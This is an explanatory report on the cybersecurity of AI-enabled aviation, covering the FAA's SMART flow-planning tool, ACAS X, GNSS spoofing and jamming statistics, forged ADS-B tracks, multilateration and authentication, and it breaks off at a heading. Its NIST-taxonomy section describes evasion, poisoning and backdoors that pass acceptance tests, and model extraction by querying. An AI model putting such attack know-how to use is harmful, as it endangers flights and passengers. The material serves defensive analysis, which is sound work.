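# Cybersecurity of AI-Enabled Aviation Systems: Data, Models and Networks

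## What AI does in aviation and how it can be attacked

Aircraft, airports and air traffic services increasingly rely on artificial intelligence for jobs such as forecasting afternoon congestion, choosing an escape manoeuvre when two aircraft come too close, or finding a runway in a camera image. Some of these programs are learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Others come from optimisation, in which engineers describe a problem mathematically and a computer works out the best response to each situation in advance. Both kinds depend on outside data that arrive by radio, from satellites, or over networks that airlines, weather services and contractors share. Cybersecurity here means protecting the data, models and networks from people who want to make them fail or to copy their contents.

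Much of this happens in air traffic management (ATM), the services that plan traffic flows and keep aircraft apart, including air traffic control. The evidence about attacks varies widely in strength. Flight crews encounter false satellite-navigation signals in daily operations. Attacks on machine-learning components have been demonstrated almost entirely in laboratories and simulators, and many other threats rest only on arguments about what a capable intruder could do.

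### SMART and the planning of traffic flows

On 21 September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, began limited use of a planning tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) around Washington's three main airports. The tool is meant to address a coordination problem between airlines and the FAA. According to the agency's one-page fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, they often plan from different data on different timelines, so a conflict may be discovered only when a flight is at the gate, taxiing or already in the air.

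SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to forecast where demand will exceed capacity and recommend other routes or departure times. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that it plans from hours to weeks ahead and is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. Davis (2026) reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, the software runs in the cloud alongside the FAA's existing systems and gives the agency and the airlines a shared view. Its data comes from a larger platform, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which SMART's contractor, Air Space Intelligence, is also building under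 a 12-year, $875 million contract.

People review each recommendation before it changes a flight. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026), FAA specialists in Washington analyse the AI output and forward recommendations to the agency's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The center sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act. An accepted reroute then goes to the airline, which can also refuse it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

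By 10 November the FAA had counted 180 rerouted flights, each saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Atlanta-area facilities had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. These figures come from the agency itself and a supportive airline, and the 86% acceptance rate could mean either that the tool is usually right or that reviewers usually agree with it.

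The rollout has been contentious, largely because the FAA has made so little of its testing public. On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress called on the agency to suspend the Washington launch. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and that several sources had told them frontline staff heard of the launch only days ahead or not at all (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They also cited recent AI cybersecurity incidents as a concern. On 10 November the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to all 22 air route traffic control centers, which handle high-altitude traffic across the country. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, noted that the announcement did not address the questions about safety testing and training. But federal officials told reporters that phased testing, employee training and assessments had come before the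 expansion, according to Davis. The controllers' union told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool.

Twenty-four House Democrats sent a second letter on 24 November. They noted that the expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period and asked what data had justified it. They also asked what redundancies would keep air traffic control reliable if SMART failed, as CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reported. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has responded to such concerns by saying that SMART is essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers remain in charge.

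The FAA's most recent account of SMART's status comes from its administrator, Bryan Bedford, who testified to a House subcommittee on 1 December. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports his statement that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines and had widened the trial because aviation companies and other users asked to test other routes. He also said the software runs separately from the systems controllers use in towers and en route centers. So SMART is in use nationally, as an advisory tool, before its validation is complete. When asked for the benchmarks that would show it was ready to expand, Bedford mentioned an embedded safety officer and the separation from controller systems but named no specific measure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the validation covers deliberately false data as well as ordinary weather and traffic.

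### Collision avoidance, landing, speech and maintenance

SMART's users have hours to think, but a collision avoidance system must work in seconds. TCAS, the system in wide airline use, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. When a collision looks possible within less than a minute, it gives the crew a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Engineers wrote its logic by hand. Its successor family, ACAS X, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for the FAA, gets its advice from optimisation. The designers describe an encounter as a set of states (relative altitude, vertical speeds, time to closest approach) and assign probabilities to how both aircraft may move next. They also assign a very large penalty to a collision and small penalties to alerting the crew or reversing an earlier instruction. A computer works backward from the moment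 of closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty for every state. The aircraft carries the results in a table, and the system looks up the entry that matches its current measurements.

ACAS X does not learn from flight data, so an attacker has no conventional training set to corrupt, but the system depends on truthful measurements as much as any learned component does. Researchers have trained neural networks to replace its very large tables, which saves memory and turns an optimised component into a learned one. Standards for ACAS X exist, but most airliners still carry TCAS, and the neural-network versions remain at the research stage.

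Camera-based landing is in flight testing. In 2020 Airbus completed a project in which a large airliner taxied, took off and landed automatically with the help of image recognition. A neural network typically locates the runway in each frame, and the system then uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position relative to it. Camera-based landing is attractive because it needs no radio equipment on the ground, but anything in the camera's field of view becomes an input to the system.

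Speech recognition is mostly still being tested. The software transcribes radio calls between controllers and pilots and extracts the call sign and the instruction. It can then fill in a flight's electronic label or flag a pilot's readback that does not match the controller's instruction. The software is easier to use in training simulators and after-the-fact safety analysis because mistakes there do not affect an aircraft in flight.

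Many airlines already use predictive maintenance routinely. Models trained on sensor records and repair histories estimate when a pump or valve will fail, so engineers can replace it at a convenient time. A saboteur has more reason to suppress real warnings than to trigger false ones. False warnings cost money, but someone usually notices them, whereas a suppressed warning goes unnoticed until the part fails or a scheduled inspection finds the wear.

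### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists classify harm by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that it works when its users need it. In a system with a learned component, integrity applies to both the data and the model. Data integrity means that the data are current and unaltered from what their legitimate source produced. Model integrity means that the model is the one its developers approved and has not been corrupted in training, storage or update.

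The distinction between data and model follows from the two phases of a learned component, training and inference. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. During inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model computes outputs from new inputs. An attacker who corrupts training changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards, while one who corrupts inputs at inference changes only the outputs computed while the interference lasts.

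Passengers notice a loss of availability before any other security failure, but recent cases show that an outage reveals little about its cause. On 13 November 2026, three days after the SMART expansion, the FAA halted departures across the country for between four and five hours. That evening, Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reported more than 10,000 delayed flights and 5,000 cancellations. Some people immediately suspected SMART, but its maker denied any connection, and the Homeland Security Secretary saw no indication of a threat. According to sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), an update to the network linking the air traffic control system had caused a reboot, a crash and then the outage. A nationwide stop in 2023 also raised fears of a cyberattack until the FAA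 found that contract workers had deleted critical files by mistake. On the day SMART launched, a construction crew in New Jersey cut a fibre line and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast, as FedScoop noted. All three events should be recorded as accidents, though they show what an attacker could achieve by reaching the same equipment.

### One position report, from satellite to rerouted flight

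The FAA lists real-time position updates, flight plans and airline schedules among the data that FMDS analyses. The steps below follow a single aircraft position through the usual stages for surveillance data, though SMART's internal arrangement may differ in detail. Except where noted, the attacks described are possibilities inferred from the design.

1. A receiver on the aircraft computes its position from GNSS, the global navigation satellite systems such as GPS and Galileo. Most civil signals carry no proof of origin. An attacker can drown them out (jamming) or send false ones that the receiver takes for genuine (spoofing). Both happen in operation.

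2. The aircraft broadcasts that position by ADS-B, Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast. These messages are unauthenticated too, so someone with a transmitter could announce an aircraft that does not exist. In step 1 a real aircraft reports a false position in good faith; here no aircraft need be involved.

3. Ground stations receive the broadcast, and software merges it with radar and other sources into a track. One such source is multilateration, which locates a transmitter from the different times at which several receivers hear it. This is the first good opportunity to catch a lie, provided that an independent source covers the area. An intruder on the ground network could alter the track after the comparison.

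4. The track enters a database with schedules, weather and flight plans. Someone with stolen credentials, or inside a company that supplies one of the streams, could change records, delete them or hold them back. Delay is easy to overlook as a form of attack. Bedford told the House subcommittee about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture reflected, so that 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert, as MeriTalk reports. Nobody attacked anything that day, but a person who deliberately held back a weather feed could produce the same mismatch.

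5. Archived tracks may later serve as training data. False records that did no visible harm on the day can then shape the next version of a forecast.

6. The model computes its forecast. An attacker could have tampered with the stored model or its update, or could have arranged the inputs so that an untouched model gives a wrong answer.

7. Specialists and local managers review the recommendation, and the airline accepts or declines it. An intruder could change the recommendation between the model and the reviewer, or simply make the display unavailable.

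Human review at the last step can stop a recommendation that looks odd. It is less effective against false data from the first four steps, because the reviewer's screen may draw on the same data as the model. If false data shows a line of storms across a route, a reroute around it looks sensible. To catch the error, the reviewer needs a source that the attacker has not tampered with, such as a pilot's report or a separate weather radar, and time to consult it.

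The separation that Bedford described limits the consequences of a false SMART forecast. Such a forecast could send flights on longer routes, hold them at the gate or push traffic into a busy sector, but SMART issues no instructions to aircraft, and controllers would still be monitoring the spacing. However, the separation applies mainly to SMART's output, and a false position that enters at step 1 or 2 can reach controllers' displays by a separate route, whether or not SMART exists. Collision avoidance lacks this protection because another aircraft's signal can trigger an advisory within seconds, and crews train to begin the manoeuvre almost at once.

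### The NIST taxonomy of attacks on models

The usual vocabulary for attacks on learned components comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a revised taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it treats predictive and generative AI separately. SMART, runway detectors and maintenance forecasts are all predictive. The taxonomy's three main groups of attacks on predictive AI are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

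In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model at inference so that the model gives a wrong output. For instance, markings could cause a vision model to misplace a runway. The attack does not change the model's parameters, so a check of the model file would not detect it. The mathematics of finding such a change is covered under camera-based landing.

A poisoning attack happens earlier, through the training data or a pre-trained component that the developers build on. NIST classifies poisoning by its effect. Availability poisoning makes the model worse overall, which ordinary tests have a fair chance of revealing. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning plants hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A backdoored model can pass every acceptance test, since testers who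 do not know the trigger have no reason to include it. NIST's taxonomy also covers model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model's parameters directly.

Model extraction, which NIST places among the privacy attacks, is theft by questioning. The attacker submits inputs, records the outputs and uses the pairs to reconstruct the model or train an imitation. For a very simple model the arithmetic is plain. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of *d* inputs plus a constant:

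*y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b*

A linear model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, and an attacker can recover them all with *d* + 1 suitably chosen queries if the answers are exact, so a model with 200 inputs takes 201 queries. Copying a neural network takes far more queries and usually produces only an approximation. Rounding or limiting the answers increases the number of queries further. Even an imperfect copy lets an attacker rehearse evasion attacks in private, and experiments in other fields have repeatedly shown that inputs that cause errors in one model often cause errors in another that does the same job.

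How much model extraction matters in aviation depends on the system. SMART's recommendations reach many people at airlines and FAA facilities, so an insider might collect outputs over months. Copying the model this way would be slow, because the insider could not freely choose the inputs. This threat is supported only by argument. An industry standard sets out the logic of ACAS X, so there is little to steal, and the system has to remain safe against an attacker who has read the standard.

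Goals, access and knowledge together describe an attacker, and they vary independently. The goal might be disruption, a particular wrong output (such as an aircraft disappearing from the picture) or information. Access ranges from a radio transmitter outside an airport fence, through an account at a data supplier, to write permission on the training set. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only observe its outputs; NIST uses "gray-box" for the cases in between. Researchers often assume a white-box attacker because a defence that survives one should also survive a less informed attacker. However, a successful white-box attack in a simulator proves only that a weakness exists, not that someone with a radio and no inside knowledge could find and use it.

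### Why ordinary failure rates do not bound attacks

Models make mistakes even when no one attacks them. A runway detector may fail in low sun, and a traffic forecast may miss a storm. Testers measure the rate of these accidental errors by running the model on cases drawn at random from normal operation. If the model makes no errors on *n* independent cases, they can say with 95% confidence that its error rate in normal operation is below about 3/*n*. For example, 30,000 error-free approaches would support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000.

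An attacker does not draw cases at random. Write *A(x)* for all the inputs into which the attacker could turn an ordinary input *x*, including *x* itself. The failure rate under attack is then the chance that *A(x)* contains at least one input on which the model errs:

*p_attack = Pr[some x′ in A(x) makes the model err] ≥ p*

The measured *p* is only a lower bound on *p_attack*, which can still be as high as 1. For example, a detector might fail only when a certain pattern of marks lies near the runway threshold, and that pattern might occur by chance once in a million approaches. Even a very large test would probably miss it, but an attacker who knows the pattern and can paint it there can make the detector fail every time.

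For the same reason, attacks undermine a calculation that aviation safety relies on. Designers aim to make catastrophic failures extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion flight hours, partly by combining independent parts. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 100 million. But a single false GNSS signal can mislead every receiver on the aircraft at once, along with every system that takes its position from them, so the probabilities can no longer be multiplied this way. Unlike accidental failures, attacks can also be timed for the worst moment, such as a busy evening with thunderstorms nearby or a flight through airspace with thin radar cover.

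Engineers need another way to bound attacks. They can shrink *A(x)*, for example by authenticating messages or checking them against an independent sensor, or they can try to prove that the model behaves acceptably on every input in *A(x)*. Either way, the bound depends on an assumption about what the attacker can reach, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

It is also difficult to tell afterwards whether an error was accidental or deliberate. If a late weather feed causes a wrong forecast, the model's records look the same whether a server was slow or an intruder delayed the data. Investigators have to check network logs, the original sensor readings and copies of the feed that took another path, which is possible only if the operator kept them.

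## False satellite positions and false aircraft tracks

Someone with a radio transmitter can interfere with the first two steps of a position report, satellite reception and the ADS-B broadcast, without breaking into any network. Of the two, only satellite interference is a daily problem for airline crews. Most of what researchers know about forged ADS-B broadcasts comes from laboratory work.

### How a receiver computes position and time

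Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the time of transmission. A receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond, to get a distance. The receiver's clock is much less accurate than the atomic clocks on the satellites, so all its distances contain the same unknown error. For satellite *i* the measured distance is

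*ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b*

where *sᵢ* is the satellite's position, *x* is the receiver's position, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the receiver's clock error. Position has three coordinates, so together with the clock error there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for them. The solution includes the exact time as well as the position. A good deal of aviation equipment on the ground uses GNSS only for the time.

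Satellite navigation signals are extremely weak when they reach an aircraft. A jammer covers them with noise, so the receiver loses its position and the avionics usually alert the crew. A spoofer transmits imitation signals whose content and timing cause the receiver's normal calculations to give a wrong position. According to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers, current avionics do not detect spoofing automatically and give crews no specific alert. The effects of spoofing can begin at once or after a delay, and a position that drifts slowly is harder to notice than one that jumps.

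The equation also explains why spoofing can affect a whole area. If one antenna transmits all the false signals, the trip to the aircraft delays each of them equally, and the receiver treats a shared delay as an error in its own clock. Every aircraft that accepts the signals therefore computes roughly the same false position, wherever it really is.

CANSO attributes nearly all spoofing to states that are fighting or preparing for conflict, and believes airliners are not the intended targets. Some researchers think part of it is more deliberate. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), Todd Humphreys judged that interference from places far from the front lines in Ukraine, such as Kaliningrad, was more likely to be offensive.

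### What a false position does on board

A false position may cause the flight management system, which guides the aircraft along its route, to steer toward the wrong place or show the crew a shifted map. The terrain awareness and warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and sounds a "pull up" warning if it predicts a collision. A false position near high ground can therefore trigger a sudden warning when the aircraft is over flat land or sea.

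CANSO describes an aircraft that received a ground proximity warning in April 2024 while at 1,800 feet, in good visibility and cleared to land. The crew abandoned the approach and climbed to about 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published procedure stopped the climb at 2,000 feet. No other aircraft was above it, and it landed safely on a later approach. The crew reacted as they should to a terrain warning, which is why false ones are dangerous. Frequent false warnings also create a risk that a crew will ignore a real one.

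False time can also disrupt CPDLC, the text link that carries controllers' instructions. CPDLC stamps each message from the aircraft with the onboard time. If that time disagrees with the ground system's clock, the ground system may end the connection, and the controller and crew have to go back to voice.

These faults can outlast the interference. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airline trade association IATA, found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover in a sample of about 370,000 flights. An airliner at 800 km/h covers 400 km in that time, so its receiver can still be faulty in airspace where nobody is transmitting false signals.

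According to CANSO, ADS-B broadcasts depend on GNSS and do not take positions from the aircraft's other navigation systems. If the GNSS position is false, the crew may know from ground beacons where they are while their aircraft continues to broadcast the false position to everyone else. Such a broadcast is still genuine in the sense that it comes from the aircraft it names.

### What an ADS-B message contains

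An ADS-B message contains the aircraft's unique address and, depending on the message type, its call sign, position, altitude or velocity. Aircraft also broadcast quality codes that indicate how far the reported position might be from the true one. The system is designed so that any suitable receiver can read these messages, which lets aircraft and ground stations from different countries use one another's reports without prior arrangement.

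The same openness means a message contains no proof of its sender. Each message ends with a checksum, a short number computed from the rest of the message. Receivers use it to discard messages that noise has damaged. Since computing the checksum requires no secret key, a forger can produce a correct one for any content.

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists ghost tracks, changed identities, overwritten messages and flooding among the threats to ADS-B. An attacker can inject messages for a nonexistent aircraft, alter a real aircraft's messages by transmitting over them, or suppress them by jamming or flooding the frequency. Other sensors covering the area would give different readings in each case.

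| Case | Source of the transmission | What radar shows | What multilateration shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS spoofing | The real aircraft | The aircraft at its true position | The aircraft at its true position |
| Injected message | The attacker | No aircraft at the claimed position | The attacker's transmitter |
| Altered message | The attacker, on top of the real aircraft | The aircraft at its true position | Different versions of the message at different receivers, or the attacker's transmitter |
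| Suppressed message | The attacker's interference, on top of the real aircraft | The aircraft at its true position | Too few usable messages to locate the aircraft |

Altering or suppressing signals requires more control over where and when they arrive than injecting false ones. An attacker near one ground station may overpower an aircraft's signal there while a station 100 km away receives it normally. Flooding is cruder, and the sudden mass of tracks or loss of reports would make it obvious that something was wrong.

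The experimental evidence is old and fairly narrow. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) cites work by Costin and colleagues, who simulated attacks on ADS-B with a transmitter that anyone could buy. This supports the claim that forging a message takes no rare equipment. However, a simulation of the radio link cannot show whether a controller who also has radar would act on a forged track.

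### How much interference there is

Interference with GNSS has much better statistics, although they do not all measure the same thing. Aircraft in IATA's data-sharing programme lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional and may rise. Aircraft record these data themselves, so the rates do not depend on whether a busy crew files a report. But they cover losses of signal, not spoofing, for which IATA is still developing a measure. Loss of signal became much more common in 2024 and then almost levelled off. Spoofing could have kept growing without affecting the rate, because a receiver that accepts a false signal still reports a position.

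Two press accounts of IATA's annual safety report disagree about what its figures measure. According to Aviacionaldia's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026), reported jamming rose by 67% and spoofing by 193% compared with 2023. RTÉ applies both percentages to interference in general. Both increases exceed the 43% rise in recorded GPS losses over the same two years.

On 25 November 2026, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, listed 43 flight information regions as affected in the previous seven days. These regions are the large blocks into which states divide airspace for air traffic services. Ankara was first on the list, followed by the Emirates, Yangon and Lahore. The list also included Warsaw, Helsinki, Tallinn, Vilnius and Riga.

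EASA builds the list from one of the quality codes in ADS-B broadcasts. The code runs from 0, for an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles, to 11, for a position within 7.5 metres, and EASA treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad. For each region, it divides the number of aircraft with bad values by the total number of aircraft that day. It does this only if several aircraft in the same area have the problem and each had a good signal earlier in its flight. This method works well for jamming, but a spoofed receiver may attach a good quality code to a false position. EASA therefore also looks for pairs of positions that would imply an impossible speed. This check catches a sudden jump of 200 km but may miss a slow drift.

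The available totals for spoofing come from reports. EASA counted about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarises an Aviation Week article. It also quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times higher, which would be about 300,000 incidents. A multiplier that large mainly shows how little anyone can conclude from the reports alone.

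CANSO describes the consequences in one unnamed region beside a conflict zone, where controllers filed 2,653 reports of interference in 2024, including 799 of spoofing. In 513 cases, about one in five, a controller had to give the crew headings because the aircraft could no longer navigate on its own. Fifty aircraft deviated from their clearances. Nine of them climbed suddenly, and one of those climbs brought an aircraft too close to another at 38,000 feet. Most events caused extra work, and a small fraction removed a margin of safety. These proportions cover only reported cases, and crews may be more likely to report the serious ones.

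According to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, six states told ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, that interference had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights around the Baltic between January and April 2025. In April, it affected more than 27% of flights in the region. The states traced the signals to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov. A year later, specialists in Latvia cautiously noted an improvement, although incidents remained well above pre-2022 levels, according to BB.lv's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026).

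The problem has also spread beyond Europe's conflict zones. The airline associations IATA and ALTA told an ICAO meeting in *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) that signal losses had risen significantly since September 2025 over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean. In the United States, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA had not finished assessing the risks of spoofing and jamming.

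None of these figures includes forged ADS-B messages. An aircraft that appears in the wrong place over the Black Sea is almost certainly a real aircraft whose receiver has picked up false satellite signals, so it would be wrong to cite it as evidence of injected ghost tracks.

### How false tracks reach learned components

The effects of false positions on learned components have to be inferred from how those components use data, because the interference figures do not measure them. A traffic forecast estimates how many aircraft will be in each sector of airspace at each time, so one false position can add an aircraft to one sector and remove it from another. For an aircraft flying at 800 km/h, an error of 100 km along the route changes the predicted arrival time by seven and a half minutes. Where ADS-B is the only source, the model receives the false report as an ordinary input.

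Spoofed positions cause a longer-lasting problem when they remain in recorded data used to train models. Ordinary measurement errors scatter in all directions and partly cancel out over many flights, but spoofing errors do not, because one transmitter tends to place many aircraft at the same false position. If a route-prediction model is trained on a year of archived ADS-B tracks and enough of them are spoofed, it may learn that traffic regularly jumps to a place where no aircraft went.

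Screening the archive by quality code can miss spoofed positions, because they may carry good codes. Deleting every flight that crossed an affected area would remove the false positions but bias the archive, because interference depends on place and altitude. Around the Baltic in April 2025, this would have removed more than a quarter of the flights. The model would then have the least data on traffic in the airspace where controllers most need help. It is better to replace the false positions with radar tracks, if the operator kept them, and to mark the periods of interference so that developers can test the model on them separately.

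Nobody in this account was trying to damage a model. A transmitter installed for military reasons is enough to contaminate an archive accidentally, but an attacker who knew which archive a developer used could also choose false positions to damage the model.

### Inertial navigation and radar

An inertial navigation system gives the crew an independent onboard check. It starts from a known position and adds up the accelerations and rotations its sensors measure. It uses no radio input, so a spoofer cannot interfere with it directly.

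Small sensor errors accumulate, however. A system that may drift by up to two nautical miles an hour could be six miles off after three hours without a correction. A monitor that compares its position with GNSS has to tolerate that much disagreement to avoid constant false alarms, so a spoofer who shifts the GNSS position by five miles stays within the tolerance. Many aircraft also use GNSS to correct the drift, producing a hybrid position. EASA lists errors in hybrid positions among the symptoms of spoofing. Once false GNSS data has entered the correction, comparing the hybrid position with GNSS is no longer an independent check. Distances to ground beacons can help where states have kept enough beacons.

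Controllers can use ground radar to check an aircraft's reported position. Primary radar sends out a pulse and measures the reflection, so it works even if everything the aircraft transmits is wrong. Secondary radar queries the aircraft's transponder and gets the distance from the timing of the reply and the bearing from the direction of the antenna. It does not need the aircraft's GNSS position, but it is less independent than primary radar because it takes the identity and altitude from the reply. Much of the ocean has no radar coverage, and mountains hide low aircraft.

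Some radars also use GNSS time to stamp their data before sending it to the control centre. According to CANSO, their tracks can become unavailable when interference corrupts that time signal. One of the 2,653 reports from the region beside a conflict zone concerned radar.

### Multilateration, with a worked example

Multilateration checks the broadcast itself. Two receivers on the ground record when the same message arrives. If the transmitter is at distances *d₁* and *d₂* from them, the difference in arrival times should be

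*Δt = (d₁ − d₂) / c*

Suppose an ADS-B message gives a position 80 km from one receiver and 50 km from a second. The path difference is 30 km, so the message should reach the first receiver about 100 microseconds after the second. The receivers measure a delay of only 40 microseconds, which corresponds to 12 km. The 18 km discrepancy means that either the reported position is false or the receivers' clocks are wrong.

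An 18 km mismatch in path difference means the true source is at least 9 km from the claimed position, and possibly much farther, because moving a transmitter by 1 km changes the path difference by at most 2 km. The mismatch could come from a real aircraft whose GNSS receiver was spoofed or from a forger on the ground. More receivers can locate the source, and if radar shows an aircraft there, spoofed GNSS is the likelier explanation.

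Receiver geometry determines what the check can detect. With only two receivers, all points with the same path difference lie on a curve, or on a curved surface if altitude is included. A forger anywhere on the curve through the claimed position would produce the expected time difference. A third receiver adds a second curve, which usually crosses the first at only one or two points. A fourth makes it possible to solve for altitude as well.

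The angle between the receivers matters too. If the directions from the aircraft to the two receivers are an angle *θ* apart, a small movement *m* changes the path difference by at most

*2m · sin(θ/2)*

A timing error of one microsecond adds 300 metres to the measured difference between an aircraft's distances to two receivers. If the aircraft is directly between the receivers, a movement of 150 metres would produce the same change. If both receivers are far away and 10 degrees apart as seen from the aircraft, it would have to move about 1.7 km. The same equipment therefore checks positions much less precisely far outside the network than in the middle of it.

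Every receiver also has to pick up the message. The signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a low aircraft's message may reach only one station, and a time difference can't be calculated from a single arrival time.

Clock errors can invalidate the calculation. In the example, a 60-microsecond disagreement between the two receivers' clocks would produce the 18 km discrepancy even if the aircraft had reported its true position. Working clocks agree far more closely than that. But most multilateration systems synchronise their stations by GPS, as CANSO points out. Interference strong enough to affect the ground stations could therefore disrupt both the aircraft's position and the check on it at once. A clock source that does not depend on satellites removes this shared weakness.

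### Authentication and why it is slow to arrive

Cross-checks detect some false data after it arrives. With authentication, a receiver can reject forged data because the data lacks proof of origin. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, has offered a free authentication service since July 2025. A satellite uses a secret key to compute a short code from its navigation message, sends the code, and releases the key a little later. Receivers then use the key to verify the code. To produce a valid code in time, a forger would need the key before its release.

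The authentication code protects the content of the message but not its arrival time, and a receiver's position depends on both. An attacker can therefore cause a position error by recording genuine signals and retransmitting them with a delay, unless the receiver detects the delay in another way. Authentication also does not protect against jamming.

Airliners are unlikely to benefit from signal authentication soon. The *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (EASA and EUROCONTROL, 2026) lists work on signal authentication standards among its mid- and long-term actions, under the heading "post 2030". EASA and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, expect interference to continue and see no short-term way to give every aircraft type its own technical fix. Aircraft use GNSS in many connected systems, so a new receiver has to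 meet agreed standards and then work with the equipment already on board each type. Meanwhile, the two organisations are relying on procedures: backup navigation aids, crew training, and better sharing of warnings. The July 2026 revision of EASA's safety bulletin added standard phrases for crews and controllers to use during interference (EASA, 2026).

A revised receiver standard, due for consultation in 2026 or 2027, will require receivers to recover once the aircraft has left the affected area. This would address the long recovery times in IATA's sample.

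ADS-B messages are hard to authenticate because they are short. A message on the main international link has 112 bits, of which 56 are for content such as position. A common type of digital signature takes 512 bits and would fill the content of ten messages, on a frequency already crowded with other transponder traffic. Shorter codes with delayed keys, like Galileo's, would take less space, but receivers would have to wait for the key before they could trust a position.

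Countries would also need to agree on who issues keys to aircraft, how ground stations and other aircraft obtain them, and what happens when someone steals one. Ghazanfari and colleagues still describe authenticated ADS-B as something to explore. Even perfect signatures would not prevent GNSS spoofing, because an aircraft receiving false satellite signals would sign its false position with a valid key.

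During a transition to signed messages, ground stations would have to accept unsigned ones for as long as many aircraft had old transponders, and a forger could pretend to be one of those aircraft. The first airlines to pay for new equipment would gain little protection from ghost tracks, so each airline would have a reason to wait for the others.

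## Forged text messages and cloned voices

Unlike a false position, which misleads equipment first, a false instruction goes directly to a pilot, who may turn or descend because of it. Controllers give most instructions by voice radio and a growing share by text. In ordinary use, neither channel authenticates the sender.

### How instructions reach the cockpit

On voice radio, a controller and all the crews in a sector share one frequency, and anyone with a transmitter in range can speak on it. Speakers identify themselves by call sign. The crew repeats the important parts of each instruction (a readback), and the controller listens for mistakes. Other crews also hear the exchange and sometimes notice an error.

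Controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC) replaces speech with text, mostly from a fixed list of phrases. The crew can reply that it will comply, that it cannot, or that the controller should stand by. Before the first message, the aircraft logs on and the ground system matches the aircraft's identity with a flight plan. Each message has a reference number that links the reply to its instruction. These checks prevent mix-ups between flights, but they rely on details that a forger could copy.

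ACARS is older than CPDLC and has more general uses. Airlines use it for weather, departure times, loading figures and engine reports. Ghazanfari and colleagues also describe it as a way to send flight plans to the flight management system. Many long-haul aircraft receive their CPDLC messages over the ACARS network, so a weakness in ACARS can also affect controllers' instructions.

| Channel | What links a message to its sender | Who notices a forgery |
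|---|---|---|
| Voice radio | A spoken call sign and a plausible way of speaking | Possibly the controller or any crew on the frequency |
| CPDLC | A logon matched to a flight plan, and reference numbers | Possibly the crew it addresses, or the controller if a reply arrives |
| ACARS | The aircraft and flight identifiers in the message | Possibly the crew or the airline's staff |

A standard for securing ACARS exists, but few airlines have adopted it. In *Economy Class Crypto* (2017), Smith, Moser and colleagues collected months of live traffic and found that 99% of it was unencrypted. The encrypted messages, most of them from private and government aircraft, used a cipher that replaced each character with another, and the researchers broke it easily.

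### GAO's audit of September 2026

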